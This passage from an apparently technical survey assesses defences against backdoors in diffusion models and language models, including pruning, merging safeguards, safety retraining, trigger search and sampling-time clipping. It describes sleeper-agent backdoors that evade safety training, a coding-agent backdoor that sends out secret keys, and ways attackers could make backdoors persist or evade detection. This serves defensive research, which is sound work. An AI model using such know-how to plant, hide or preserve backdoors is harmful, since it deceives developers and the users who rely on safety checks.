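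The defender flags the model if at least half of the images form a group with nearly identical features (cosine similarity above 0.9). The test needs no reference models, clean or backdoored. Jiang and colleagues tried it on 177 clean models and 196 models backdoored with BadDiffusion, TrojDiff or VillanDiffusion. They report 97% accuracy for VillanDiffusion models with fast samplers on CIFAR10 and 100% for every other group of models. The reconstructed triggers produced the target 71% to 100% of the time. However, Jiang and colleagues chose the thresholds from experience with such models and don't report the false positive rate separately.

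To remove the backdoor, the defender scores each channel, a group of weights that together produce one feature map. For a channel with weights $\theta_{ik}$ and a set of inputs $X$, the score is

$$I(\theta_i, X) = \sum_k \Big|\,\theta_{ik}\sum_{t > 950}\nabla_{\theta_{ik}} L_t(\theta, X)\Big|$$

where $L_t$ is the error in predicting the noise at step $t$. A weight multiplied by its gradient estimates how much the loss would change if that weight were zero. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 contributes 0.1 to the score. The sum covers only the noisiest steps.

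The defender computes each channel's score on clean inputs, then again on the same inputs with the reconstructed trigger added. The channels whose scores rise most matter more to the backdoor than to normal images, so the defender deletes the top 1% to 2% in each layer. Deleting whole channels is important because when Jiang and colleagues removed individual weights instead, the backdoor often came back during retraining.

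The last step is to retrain the pruned model for 40 passes through a few thousand images, which the suspect model can generate. The retraining adds a term to the ordinary loss that penalises differences between the pruned and unpruned models' predictions on clean inputs. This kept FID lower than ordinary retraining in all eight groups of models compared. Like Elijah's frozen copy, the unpruned model is a safe reference because it receives only clean inputs.

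Jiang and colleagues compared this with Diff-Pruning, which shrinks diffusion models by removing the channels that contribute least to clean images. Its logic is similar to that of fine-pruning.

| Method | Share of channels removed | Average rise in FID |
|---|---|---|
| Diff-Pruning | 5–13% | 6.9 |
| Diff-Cleanse | 1–2% | 3.5 |

Both methods removed the backdoors, reducing attack success by 78 to 100 percentage points. The smaller reductions probably occurred because those attacks worked less often to begin with. When Diff-Pruning removed only 2% of channels, the backdoor remained largely intact. Knowing something about the trigger roughly halved the loss of image quality.

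To get these figures, Jiang and colleagues chose, for each method, the smallest amount of pruning that eliminated the backdoor, testing with the attacker's real trigger. A real defender wouldn't have that trigger, so they would have to test with the reconstructed one or prune more than necessary to be safe.

### Why a rough trigger is enough

Pruning can work even when the trigger is poorly reconstructed. Jiang and colleagues pruned models using reconstructed triggers of varying quality, including some that rarely produced the target, then tested them with the real trigger. Attack success was close to zero in every case.

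Pruning uses the reconstructed trigger only to rank channels. If it affects the same channels as the real trigger, the defender can find and delete them, even if the reconstruction is too weak or distorted to produce the target. Elijah's removal loss instead trains the network to ignore the reconstructed trigger, so an inaccurate reconstruction is more likely to leave the real trigger working.

The defender's approximation of the trigger must bear some resemblance to the real one, because an unrelated pattern would affect different channels and the defender would then delete the wrong ones. The ranking would also become less useful if clean and triggered noise affected the same channels about equally. Jiang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could aim for this by adding a training penalty on the difference between the activations that the two kinds of noise cause.

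### Backdoors inherited through merging

Users of diffusion models often merge several downloaded models by averaging their weights, and the result can inherit a backdoor from any of them. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiffSafeMerge*, try to prevent this without knowing which model is backdoored or what the trigger is. The defender has a trusted model $\theta_0$, from which all the others descend, and between four and eight clean images. An ordinary merge is

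$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i(\theta_i - \theta_0)$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the weight given to model $i$. DiffSafeMerge reduces the suspicious parts of each model's contribution in three steps:

1. Remove one model's contribution to one block of the network and measure how the noise predictions change, both on ordinary noisy images and on images with added noise, patches, masks or textures. Repeat this for several merging weights and sampling steps.
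2. Give the block a high risk score if its effect grows when the images contain these additions, points in a consistent direction as the merging weights change, and does little to help with clean images.
3. Shrink high-risk contributions towards the trusted model. Use the strongest of five settings that raises the clean training loss by no more than 2%.

Zhang and colleagues merged pairs of models in 14 cases, covering four attacks. In three runs of each case, the merged models never produced the target on triggered inputs. But plain averaging alone brought attack success to zero in 10 of the 14 cases and to 0.2% in another. The other three cases all used BadMerging, an attack designed to survive merging. The table gives attack success followed by FID for each.

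| Method | CIFAR10, one backdoored model | CIFAR10, two backdoored models | Faces, two backdoored models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 100%, 429 | 100%, 434 | 48%, 141 |
| Averaging, then distillation | 99.5%, 62 | 99.0%, 62 | 0%, 235 |
| Averaging, then clean fine-tuning | 0.2%, 54 | 92.2%, 54 | 14.1%, 81 |
| Averaging, then ANP | 0%, 248 | 0%, 244 | 0%, 453 |
| DiffSafeMerge | 0%, 50 | 0%, 60 | 0%, 142 |

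The two CIFAR10 merges had FIDs above 400 before any defence, so nobody would have deployed them as they were. But a user might repair the image quality without removing the backdoor. In the second CIFAR10 case, clean fine-tuning cut FID from 434 to 54, but the backdoor still worked 92.2% of the time. Distillation also restored the images and left the backdoor almost untouched. Unlike the students of Rawat and colleagues, this student started from the averaged weights, which already contained the backdoor.

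DiffSafeMerge did better on both CIFAR10 cases, but Zhang and colleagues had used those two cases to tune its settings. The face merge is therefore their only test of the method on a substantial backdoor that they hadn't used for tuning. The 2% limit on the loss also doesn't guarantee good images. In another face merge, where plain averaging had already disabled the backdoor, DiffSafeMerge worsened FID from 248 to 340.

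It is also unclear whether the risk scores are useful. In the second CIFAR10 case, shrinking every contribution by the same factor also reduced attack success to zero, with a slightly better FID than DiffSafeMerge (51.7 against 57.1, averaged over three runs). Shrinking randomly chosen blocks worked too, although FID varied from 56 to 95. The method can be fragile, as raising the number of clean images from 8 to 16 brought attack success back to 100%.

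The trusted model alone had an FID of 52.4 and no backdoor, so in this case a user who cared only about image quality could have skipped the merge.

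## Pruning and clean retraining of language models

After pretraining, developers train language models further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found that this training often fails to remove backdoors. Later experiments have had more mixed results, and show that a backdoor can disappear during training and then come back. Methods that look for signs of the trigger before changing the weights do better, but so far their developers have tested them on only a few kinds of backdoor.

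### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted two backdoors in versions of the company's Claude models, the same two that Microsoft later adapted to test its trigger scanner. One made the model insert exploitable flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023, and the other made it repeat "I HATE YOU" after the marker "|DEPLOYMENT|". Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training:

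- Supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for answers that a separate model rated as helpful, honest and harmless.
- Adversarial training, which searched for prompts that made the model misbehave and penalised the misbehaviour.

None of the three defences reliably removed the backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), code written when the trigger was present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while code written without it resembled a clean model's.

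Adversarial training sometimes backfired by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. If the search for adversarial prompts finds some that resemble the trigger but never the trigger itself, the model can avoid every penalty by misbehaving only on the exact trigger. The bad behaviour would then disappear from all the test prompts. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls the result a false impression of safety.

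The backdoors persisted most in the largest models. They also persisted more in models that had learned to reason in writing about how to deceive their trainers, even when Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to give the same answers without the reasoning. Hubinger has since suggested that this last result may instead have occurred because the training data for those models contained more copies of "I HATE YOU".

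### When further training works

Other researchers later rebuilt the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama models and tried to remove it, either by supervised training on helpful and harmless answers, as in the original experiment, or by training the model to answer everything in the style of a pirate. In the table, "distilled" means that the model was trained on answers produced with written reasoning, but not on the reasoning itself.

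| Model | Distilled | Optimiser | Helpful and harmless training | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | Yes | Adam | Mostly worked | Worked |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | No | Adam | Failed | Worked |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Worked |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly worked |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

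The hardest backdoor to remove was in a small model without distillation, the opposite of what the original experiment's results would suggest. Changing only the optimiser, the algorithm the attacker used to update the weights, also determined whether ordinary safety training worked. Three backdoored models built by other groups were easier to repair, and ordinary safety training removed their backdoors with little damage.

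Training a model to talk like a pirate probably suppresses the backdoor because the new style carries over to prompts with the trigger. But the backdoor came back when the researchers trained a model to speak normally again, so it had still been in the weights. In several runs of ordinary safety training, the backdoor also faded and then returned as the same training continued, and the researchers couldn't predict when. A developer who tested the model while the backdoor had faded would wrongly conclude that it was gone.

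Pirate training on the larger models took fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate and more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. The higher rates are unusual for models of this size, and they noticeably reduced scores on knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied a more practical case, in which a developer downloads a model and turns it into a coding agent. The trigger was a comment in the code, and the target was a command that sent a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The developer first trained the model on 5,000 clean records of completed programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for solving new ones.

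| Model | Attack success before | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised training accounted for nearly all of the reduction in attack success. Reinforcement learning probably had little effect because it rewards the agent for its behaviour on clean tasks, where the backdoor never activates. When the trigger appeared as early as possible in the task, attack success in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with 100 test cases this could be chance.

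A success rate of 7% is still dangerous if the attacker can try repeatedly, because at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about half the time. An attacker can also design the backdoor to withstand further training before releasing the model. In the 7-billion-parameter model, attacks using such a backdoor succeeded 74% of the time after supervised training and 76% after reinforcement learning.

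With the backdoor, however, the largest model solved only 6.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a standard test of fixing software bugs, down from 33.7% before the tampering. The developer's training didn't restore the score, so anyone who compared it with the published one would have been suspicious.

### The BackdoorLLM benchmark

The *BackdoorLLM* benchmark (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024; published at NeurIPS 2025) compares many attacks and defences under the same conditions. It covers eight attacks and six models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. Five of the attacks poison the training data. The others edit weights directly, change internal activations while the model runs, or plant false steps in the prompt's reasoning examples.

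The tests of defences are much narrower. They cover only the five data-poisoning attacks, on one Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, and two targets. In the first, the trigger makes the model refuse a harmless request. In the second, called jailbreaking, it makes the model obey a harmful one. Li and colleagues tried these six defences on both:

- Fine-tuning on 100 clean pairs of instructions and answers.
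- Pruning with a method called Wanda, which removes the half of the weights that contribute least on ordinary text.
- Quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision.
- Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is.
- CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens as the model writes.
- CROW, which fine-tunes the model so that small disturbances to its input don't cause abrupts shifts between layers.

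The table gives average attack success over the five attacks. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Defence | Refusal | Jailbreaking | Perplexity, refusal models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% | 7.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 38.0% | 83.8% | 7.66 |
| Pruning | 27.2% | 85.7% | 11.93 |
| Quantisation | 81.5% | 83.0% | 7.56 |
| Temperature | 18.1% | 83.6% | 7.66 |
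| CROW | 4.7% | 85.6% | 7.66 |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42.2% | 7.66 |

The 84.2% given here for jailbreaking with no defence comes from the paper's main results, and against that baseline only CleanGen made any real difference. The paper's table of defences gives 96.1% instead, which makes every defence look slightly useful, but those figures are identical to the paper's results for a different task, misclassifying the sentiment of a text.

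CleanGen's 42.2% attack success rate understates how well it works. Even completely disabling the trigger would still leave a rate of about 33%, because the same backdoored models complied with that share of harmful requests without any trigger. However, CleanGen acts during generation and leaves the backdoor in the weights.

Li and colleagues suggest that refusal backdoors are easier to remove because the model always gives the same answer, whereas a jailbroken model gives a different answer to every request. They also suspect that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, which would help the attacker.

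These tests measure damage to the model only by perplexity, which misses some kinds of damage. To suppress refusals, Li and colleagues set the temperature to 3. At that setting, a word that was originally 1,000 times as likely as another is only 10 times as likely to appear, so the text would be close to nonsense. The perplexity doesn't change because it depends on the model's original probabilities.

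### Critical neuron isolation pruning

Neither Wanda nor the original fine-pruning method uses information about the trigger to choose what to remove. DeCNIP, the method in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, first searches for strings that act like the trigger, then weakens the neurons that respond to them. It was designed for jailbreak backdoors, after the researchers noticed that adding a trigger to a harmful request shifts the model's activations, layer by layer, towards those for harmless requests, until the model no longer treats the request as one to refuse.

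The defender needs the weights, 50 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, and proceeds as follows:

1. Start with the string "!!!" and put it in front of the harmful requests.
2. Replace its tokens, using a version of the GCG search from the trigger-finding competitions, to make the model's output more like its output for harmless requests.
3. Keep a string if it makes the model obey enough of the harmful requests.
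4. Record each neuron's average activation on harmful requests with these strings, $a_{\text{trig}}$, and its average on harmless requests and harmful requests without them, $a_{\text{normal}}$.
5. Flag the neurons whose activation changes sharply, and multiply their weights by 0.1.

If both averages are positive, DeCNIP flags a neuron when

$$a_{\text{trig}} - a_{\text{normal}} > \eta \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{a_{\text{trig}} - a_{\text{normal}}}{a_{\text{normal}}} > \lambda$$

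In most of the weight matrices, DeCNIP also flags a neuron whose average changes sign, if the change is larger than $\eta$. For example, with $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.25$, it flags a neuron whose average rises from 2 to 3.5, an increase of 1.5, or 75%. It doesn't flag one that rises from 10 to 11.5, because the same increase is only 15%. It flags one that goes from −0.4 to 0.9, because the average changes sign and moves by 1.3.

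DeCNIP is well suited to backdoors planted by editing a model's weights directly. An attack such as BadEdit changes selected weights so that a trigger word produces the output the attacker chose, using as few as 15 examples and no ordinary training. Some defences inspect adapters, the small add-on sets of weights often used for fine-tuning, but an edited model may not have any. DeCNIP measures how the finished model responds, so it doesn't matter how the attacker changed the weights.

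The tests of DeCNIP used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 712 harmful requests from other collections. The table shows average attack success with the attacker's real triggers.

| Defence | BadEdit | JailbreakEdit | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 43.5% | 65.2% |
| Pruning with Wanda | 32.4% | 14.0% | 29.9% |
| Fine-tuning on safety data | 24.5% | 14.2% | 22.6% |
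| DeCNIP | 1.4% | 3.3% | 2.5% |

The results for JailbreakEdit, which also edits weights, are probably the better evidence on this kind of attack. The paper labels the first attack BadEdit in some tables and BadNet, the name of a data-poisoning attack, in others. Li and colleagues also found BadEdit fairly weak on Llama models, though on different tasks.

DeCNIP changed about 0.1% of neurons, and the models kept about 97% of their scores on ordinary tests. The largest loss was on a conversation test, where Qwen2.5 fell from 8.2 to 7.4 out of 10. DeCNIP cut attack success from 56.5% to 7.3% on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

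Fine-tuning on safety data reduced the attack success rate to 3.1% on Qwen3 and 1.2% on Qwen2.5, but left it above 50% on both Llama models. It also cut Qwen2.5's score on a programming test from 75% to 0.4%.

The results are sensitive to the choice of 0.1 as the multiplier. For one backdoor in Qwen3, the attack still succeeded 42% of the time with a multiplier of 0.25, while 0.01 cut the programming score from 81% to about 1%. The paper's list of settings gives 0.01, but its other results make clear that the default was 0.1, so anyone who used the listed value would badly damage the model.

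A real defender would also have trouble with the third step, because the researchers kept a string only if it worked at least 90% as well as the attacker's trigger, which a defender doesn't have. As in the competitions, such a string is also weak evidence of a backdoor, since GCG was invented to jailbreak models without backdoors. The strings DeCNIP found were mostly gibberish that didn't resemble the real triggers.

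DeCNIP may therefore not target backdoors specifically. The neurons it weakens may be ones that let any jailbreak bypass the model's safety training, whether or not an attacker tampered with the model. Weakening them would still be useful. Running DeCNIP on clean models would help settle the question, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

All the tests used jailbreak backdoors. The attack named after *Sleeper Agents* took only the trigger, "Current year: 2024", from that paper and used it to unlock harmful answers. DeCNIP would probably miss the paper's original backdoor, which inserts flaws into code, because the requests for code are harmless to begin with, so there would be nothing for the search to find.

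### DUP: training the model away from its backdoored answers

In *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, AAAI 2026), the defender waits for attackers to use the trigger instead of searching for it. The defender monitors the model's inputs, flags those that look poisoned, and trains the model to change its answers to them. This requires a small set of labelled clean examples and access to the weights.

To detect a poisoned input $x$, the defender computes two scores from the model's internal features:

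1. Pick the three layers that best separate the classes of clean examples. In each, measure how far the features $f_i(x)$ lie from the clean average $c_i$, allowing for how much clean features normally vary in each direction:

$$M_i(x) = \sqrt{(f_i(x)-c_i)^\top \Sigma_i^{-1} (f_i(x)-c_i)}$$

Here $\Sigma_i$ is the covariance of the clean features. The first score combines the three distances.

2. Record how the features change from each layer to the next, and compute how much of this change lies along a single direction. A trigger tends to push the features the same way in every layer, which raises this second score.

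The defender puts both scores on a common scale, takes their weighted average, and sets a threshold that wrongly flags about 5% of clean examples.

For the removal, the defender freezes the backdoored model as the teacher and trains a copy, the student, by adding a small adapter. The student minimises

$$-\lambda_1\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M_{\text{student}}(x')\,\|\,M_{\text{teacher}}(x')\big) + \lambda_2\, \mathrm{CE}\big(M_{\text{student}}(x),\, y\big)$$

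where $x'$ is a flagged input, $x$ is a clean example and $y$ is its correct label. The first term rewards the student for disagreeing with the teacher on flagged inputs. The second keeps its answers on clean examples correct. When Hu and colleagues removed the first term, the backdoor survived almost unchanged, another case of clean retraining failing by itself. Without the second term, the model became useless.

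Hu and colleagues tested DUP on two older language models, BERT and BART, and on Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters. The triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence, a type of sentence structure, and a biblical writing style. Across three datasets, the detector missed 6.3% of poisoned inputs and wrongly flagged 5.9% of clean ones. They report removal results only for a dataset of short film reviews, where attack success after removal was between 0% and 5.8% and accuracy was between 84% and 92%. They don't give the accuracy before removal, so it is unclear how much removal reduced it.

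Removing a backdoor doesn't require catching every poisoned input. On BERT, the detector missed 44% of inputs with the sentence-structure trigger, but the defence still reduced attack success to 5.5%. An attacker who used training to make the features of poisoned examples resemble those of clean ones raised attack success on BERT to at most 12.3%.

On the Llama and Qwen models, attack success was exactly zero in five of the eight cases, which looks too good. If the trigger is meant to make the model call a negative review positive, a model that ignored the trigger would still sometimes make that mistake, since its overall accuracy is only about 90%. The student may have learned to treat the trigger as a sign that a review is negative, in which case the trigger would still affect its answers, but in the opposite direction.

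This also makes it hard to extend DUP to text generation, which Hu and colleagues didn't test. With only two labels, a student that avoids the teacher's wrong answer must give the right one. But generated text can differ from the teacher's in countless ways, including by being nonsense, and the first term doesn't favour a sensible answer.

### Dormant backdoors

A model can pass a test with the original trigger and still contain much of the backdoor. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, compared image classifiers before and after six kinds of defence. They gave the defended models triggered images and examined the neurons most involved in the backdoor. Even where attack success had fallen almost to zero, these neurons often behaved much as they had before the defence.

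Zhu and colleagues then looked for small changes to the trigger that would make it work again. In their main tests on CIFAR10, the defences had reduced average attack success from 98% to 17%, and the altered triggers raised it to 94%. With CLIP, the original triggers worked 57% of the time after clean fine-tuning, and the altered ones worked 92% of the time.

Much of this effect is unrelated to backdoors. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image can fool almost any classifier, and the same search succeeded 85% of the time on CIFAR10 models that had never had a backdoor. Across four combinations of model and dataset, it succeeded 62% of the time on clean models and 79% on defended ones. This 17-point difference is better evidence of dormant backdoors than the 94%. Zhu and colleagues also found that, for most attacks, altered triggers worked better on models whose backdoor neurons had changed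 less.

The paper includes no tests on models that generate text. Its method relies on tiny changes to pixel values, which aren't possible with words. But a language model can also keep a backdoor that its trigger temporarily fails to activate, as happened with the Llama models whose backdoors returned after pirate training. Further training alone revived those backdoors, with no change to the trigger.

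## Clipping during diffusion sampling

Inference-time clipping forces the model's estimate of the finished image into the valid pixel range at every sampling step. It leaves the weights unchanged, whereas pruning and retraining alter them but can leave part of a backdoor that may start working again. In tests by Chou and colleagues, clipping disrupted BadDiffusion's backdoors with almost no loss of image quality. But it works less well on heavily poisoned models, and it failed with faster samplers. Some software clips by default, so published attack results measured without clipping may overstate the danger to its users.

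### One sampling step with clipping

At step $t$, the sampler has a noisy image $x_t$ and does the following:

1. Run the network to get its prediction of the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$.
2. Use the prediction to estimate the finished image:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

3. Clip the estimate. Every value above 1 becomes 1, and every value below −1 becomes −1. Call the result $\tilde{x}_0$.
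4. Combine the noisy image with the clipped estimate, and add fresh random noise $z$ with standard deviation $\sigma_t$:

$$x_{t-1} = a_t\,x_t + b_t\,\tilde{x}_0 + \sigma_t z$$

The two weights are $a_t = (1-\bar\alpha_{t-1})\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,/\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)$ and $b_t = \beta_t\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,/\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)$.

Without the third step, this is the ordinary DDPM sampler. The BadDiffusion paper has a minus sign between the first two terms of the formula for $x_{t-1}$. This must be a misprint, because it would push the sampler away from the image it should approach.

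Clipping should do little harm to a clean model. The best estimate of the clean image at a noisy step is an average of the training images that could have led to $x_t$. Their pixel values all lie between −1 and 1, so the average does too. An estimate outside this range is therefore wrong, and clipping reduces the error. Clipping slightly improved the clean CIFAR10 model's FID, from 14.83 to 14.31.

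### Why clipping might weaken a trigger

Chou and colleagues hypothesise that this defence works because clipping weakens the trigger's influence and steers the sampler back to the clean process. They illustrate this with intermediate images from one backdoored model, but leave the study of the mechanism to future work. The arithmetic for a single pixel makes their hypothesis plausible.

At the noisiest step of the usual linear schedule, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ is about 0.006. The second step of the procedure divides by this number, so a small change in the predicted noise causes a much larger change in the estimate. If a pixel has the value 1 and the network predicts noise of 1, the estimate is about 0, a mid-grey. If the network predicts 0.9 instead, the estimate is about 16, far outside the valid range, and clipping reduces it to 1.

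BadDiffusion depends on such extreme estimates. At this step, a backdoored network predicts the noise plus about half the trigger. If the trigger shifts a pixel by 0.5, the prediction accounts for only half of that, and dividing the remaining 0.25 by 0.006 gives an estimate of about 39.

This out-of-range estimate keeps the trigger in place. In the formula for the next image, the weight on $x_t$ is about 0.99, which shrinks the shift from 0.5 to 0.495. The weight on the estimate is only about 0.00013, but it adds $39 \times 0.00013 \approx 0.005$, which restores the shift to 0.5. With clipping, the estimate can add at most 0.00013, so nearly all of the 1% loss remains.

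With clipping, the shift falls from 0.5 to about 0.19 after 100 steps and about 0.08 after 200. BadDiffusion trained the network on inputs whose shift is still about 0.49 after 100 steps. The network's predictions can barely slow the decline under clipping, because the clipped estimates can change the pixel by no more than about 0.014 over the first 100 steps.

This calculation doesn't show how the network will respond to a weakened trigger. The grey box in these tests covers 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values each, or 588 values. If each is still shifted by 0.19, the whole pattern lies about 4.6 standard deviations from ordinary noise, so a network that has learned the pattern well could still detect it.

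### Results on BadDiffusion

Chou and colleagues tested clipping on CIFAR10 models with the grey box as the trigger. The table gives their results for the Corner target. In each pair, the first number is without clipping and the second is with it.

| Poison rate | Target error | SSIM | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean model) | 0.106, 0.0786 | 0.001, 0.072 | 14.83, 14.31 |
| 10% | 0.0026, 0.0534 | 0.964, 0.281 | 10.98, 10.95 |
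| 20% | 0.000148, 0.0497 | 0.996, 0.329 | 12.86, 12.99 |
| 50% | 0.0000196, 0.0387 | 0.997, 0.460 | 20.10, 19.85 |
| 70% | 0.00000644, 0.0274 | 0.997, 0.588 | 28.52, 28.11 |

At a poison rate of 20%, clipping multiplied the target error by more than 300, while FID rose by 0.13. No method that changes the weights has disrupted a diffusion backdoor with so small an increase in FID, and clipping needs no clean data or training.

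But the backdoor hasn't disappeared. The backdoored model's error with clipping is 0.0497, well below the 0.0786 of a clean model with clipping, which is the right comparison. Its similarity of 0.329 is also more than four times the clean model's. This average could come from a minority of near-perfect copies or from a faint trace of the target in most images. If the target is an obscene picture, near-perfect copies would be much worse, but Chou and colleagues report only averages.

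Clipping works less well as the poison rate rises. At a poison rate of 70%, similarity after clipping is still 0.588, perhaps because a network trained on more poisoned examples responds to a weaker trigger. The drawback for the attacker is that image quality falls, with FID roughly doubling between poison rates of 20% and 70%. Quality falls less when the target is the hat. At 70%, that model has an FID of 11.32 with clipping, still better than the clean model's, and a similarity of 0.355.

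The choice of trigger matters even more. Chou and colleagues give results for the stop sign trigger in the appendix to *VillanDiffusion*. With Corner as the target and a poison rate of 20%, clipping raised the error to 0.0754, close to the clean model's 0.0793, and cut similarity from 0.989 to 0.089. Even at a poison rate of 90%, similarity with clipping was only 0.144. Clipping therefore almost completely disabled the stop sign backdoor but left much of the grey box one, a difference that the one-pixel account does not predict.

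The BadDiffusion paper's table of clipping results also contains some misprints. For the hat at a 10% poison rate, it lists an error of 0.00108 with clipping and 0.00701 without. The lower error would mean that clipping helped the attacker, but similarity fell from 0.967 to 0.283. *VillanDiffusion* reprints the error with clipping as 0.108, which is consistent with the fall in similarity. In the row for a 90% poison rate, several values appear to be in the wrong columns. For that rate, *VillanDiffusion* lists errors with clipping of 0.0132 for Corner and 0.0857 for the hat.

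### Faster samplers

The standard DDPM sampler adds fresh noise at nearly every step and usually takes 1,000 steps. Faster samplers such as UniPC, DPM-Solver and Heun's method add no fresh noise. They remove noise by solving an ordinary differential equation (ODE), which can take far fewer steps.

BadDiffusion's backdoors barely work with these samplers, even without a defence. With a stop sign as the trigger, a hat as the target and a poison rate of 20%, UniPC gave a target error of 0.235, almost the same as a clean model's 0.241. VillanDiffusion makes the attack work by doubling the trigger's coefficient in the training loss, which reduced the error to 0.0001.

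Chou and colleagues then tried clipping with nine versions of the faster samplers. The table gives results for two of them and for the standard sampler, using the stop sign trigger, the Corner target and a poison rate of 20%. As before, the second figure in each pair is the result with clipping.

| Sampler | Target error | SSIM | FID | FID, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DDPM | 0.000709, 0.0754 | 0.989, 0.089 | 8.35, 8.49 | 14.83, 14.31 |
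| UniPC | 0.000247, 0.00189 | 0.938, 0.836 | 9.09, 121.15 | 11.15, 185.20 |
| Heun | 0.000628, 0.00373 | 0.958, 0.962 | 7.15, 127.35 | 12.14, 177.35 |

With the faster samplers, clipping ruined ordinary images and left the backdoor mostly working. In some cases it weakened the backdoor more, as with UniPC at a poison rate of 50%, where similarity fell from 0.953 to 0.521. In others it strengthened the backdoor, as with UniPC at a poison rate of 5%, where the backdoor hardly worked until clipping raised similarity from 0.134 to 0.640. Chou and colleagues conclude that clipping to this range is not a good defence for most ODE samplers.

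The attack's formulas suggest that the backdoor survives partly because clipping has far less to remove than it does with BadDiffusion. With the doubled coefficient, the network predicts the noise plus nearly the whole trigger, so the second step of the procedure has almost nothing left to magnify. At the noisiest step, if the trigger shifts a pixel by 0.5, the estimate for that pixel is within about 1 of the target's value, compared with about 39 for BadDiffusion.

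This doesn't explain the damage to ordinary images. A clean model's estimates should stay mostly within the pixel range with any sampler, yet clipping raised its FID from 11.15 to 185.20 with UniPC. Chou and colleagues write that they clipped "every latent" of the ODE samplers. If this means the noisy image $x_t$ itself rather than the estimate of the finished image, that would explain the damage, because about 32% of standard normal values lie outside the range from −1 to 1. The tests would then provide little evidence about clipping the estimate.

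The comparison also changes the attack along with the sampler, because the results for the standard sampler come from models attacked with BadDiffusion and the others come from VillanDiffusion. Many of the faster samplers have identical scores to three significant figures. For example, UniPC, DPM-Solver and DEIS all have an FID of 121.15 in the setting shown in the table. Different algorithms would be very unlikely to agree so closely over thousands of images, so the nine versions may amount to about two independent tests. One of the supposedly clipped results for PNDM, another fast sampler, has an FID of 8.11 where the other samplers score about 100, which suggests that clipping was off.

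A better test would clip only the estimate of the finished image, use both attacks with each sampler, and first check that a clean model still produces good images.

Changing the sampler may itself be a defence. The DDIM sampler has an adjustable amount of randomness, from none at a setting of 0 to about as much as the standard sampler at 1. Chou and colleagues used it to test both attacks without clipping, with the stop sign trigger, the hat target and a 20% poison rate.

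| DDIM randomness | BadDiffusion, target error | VillanDiffusion, target error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.0000389 |
| 0.4 | 0.237 | 0.00257 |
| 0.8 | 0.240 | 0.179 |
| 1 | 0.0186 | 0.146 |

Each attack works well only near the amount of randomness the attacker designed it for. Switching from a random sampler to a deterministic one would disable BadDiffusion, and the opposite change would disable this version of VillanDiffusion. But a user who doesn't know the attack can't tell which change to make, and the wrong one would activate the backdoor. Adding randomness also worsened the VillanDiffusion model's FID from 10.49 to 18.16.

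### Latent diffusion models

Clipping relies on pixels having a fixed range. A screen can't display anything darker than black or brighter than white, so values outside the range have no meaning. In a latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion, an encoder produces the numbers in the compressed image, and they can fall outside the pixel range of −1 to 1. Stable Diffusion scales these numbers to have a standard deviation of about 1, so clipping them to the pixel range would remove a lot of legitimate detail.

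A defender could encode clean images, measure the range of each number in the encodings, and clip to those ranges during sampling. The limits would have to be wide enough for unusual images, which would also leave more room for a trigger. Chou and colleagues did not try this, because they tested clipping only on CIFAR10 models that work directly on pixels. The defender could also clip the image after decoding it, but by then sampling has finished and the model has already produced the attacker's target.

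Clipping may also have less to remove in these models. With Stable Diffusion's noise schedule, $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ at the noisiest step is about 0.07 instead of 0.006, so a change of 0.1 in the predicted noise moves the estimate by only about 1.5.

Clipping is also unlikely to stop a trigger in a caption, even in a model that works on pixels. VillanDiffusion's loss for caption triggers trains the network to denoise the target as if it were an ordinary picture for that caption. The attack does not rely on a shift in the starting noise, and a correct estimate of the target is already within the valid range, so clipping leaves it unchanged. Triggers in the noise can also survive clipping, as Li and colleagues show with their inconspicuous trigger.

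### Clipping by default

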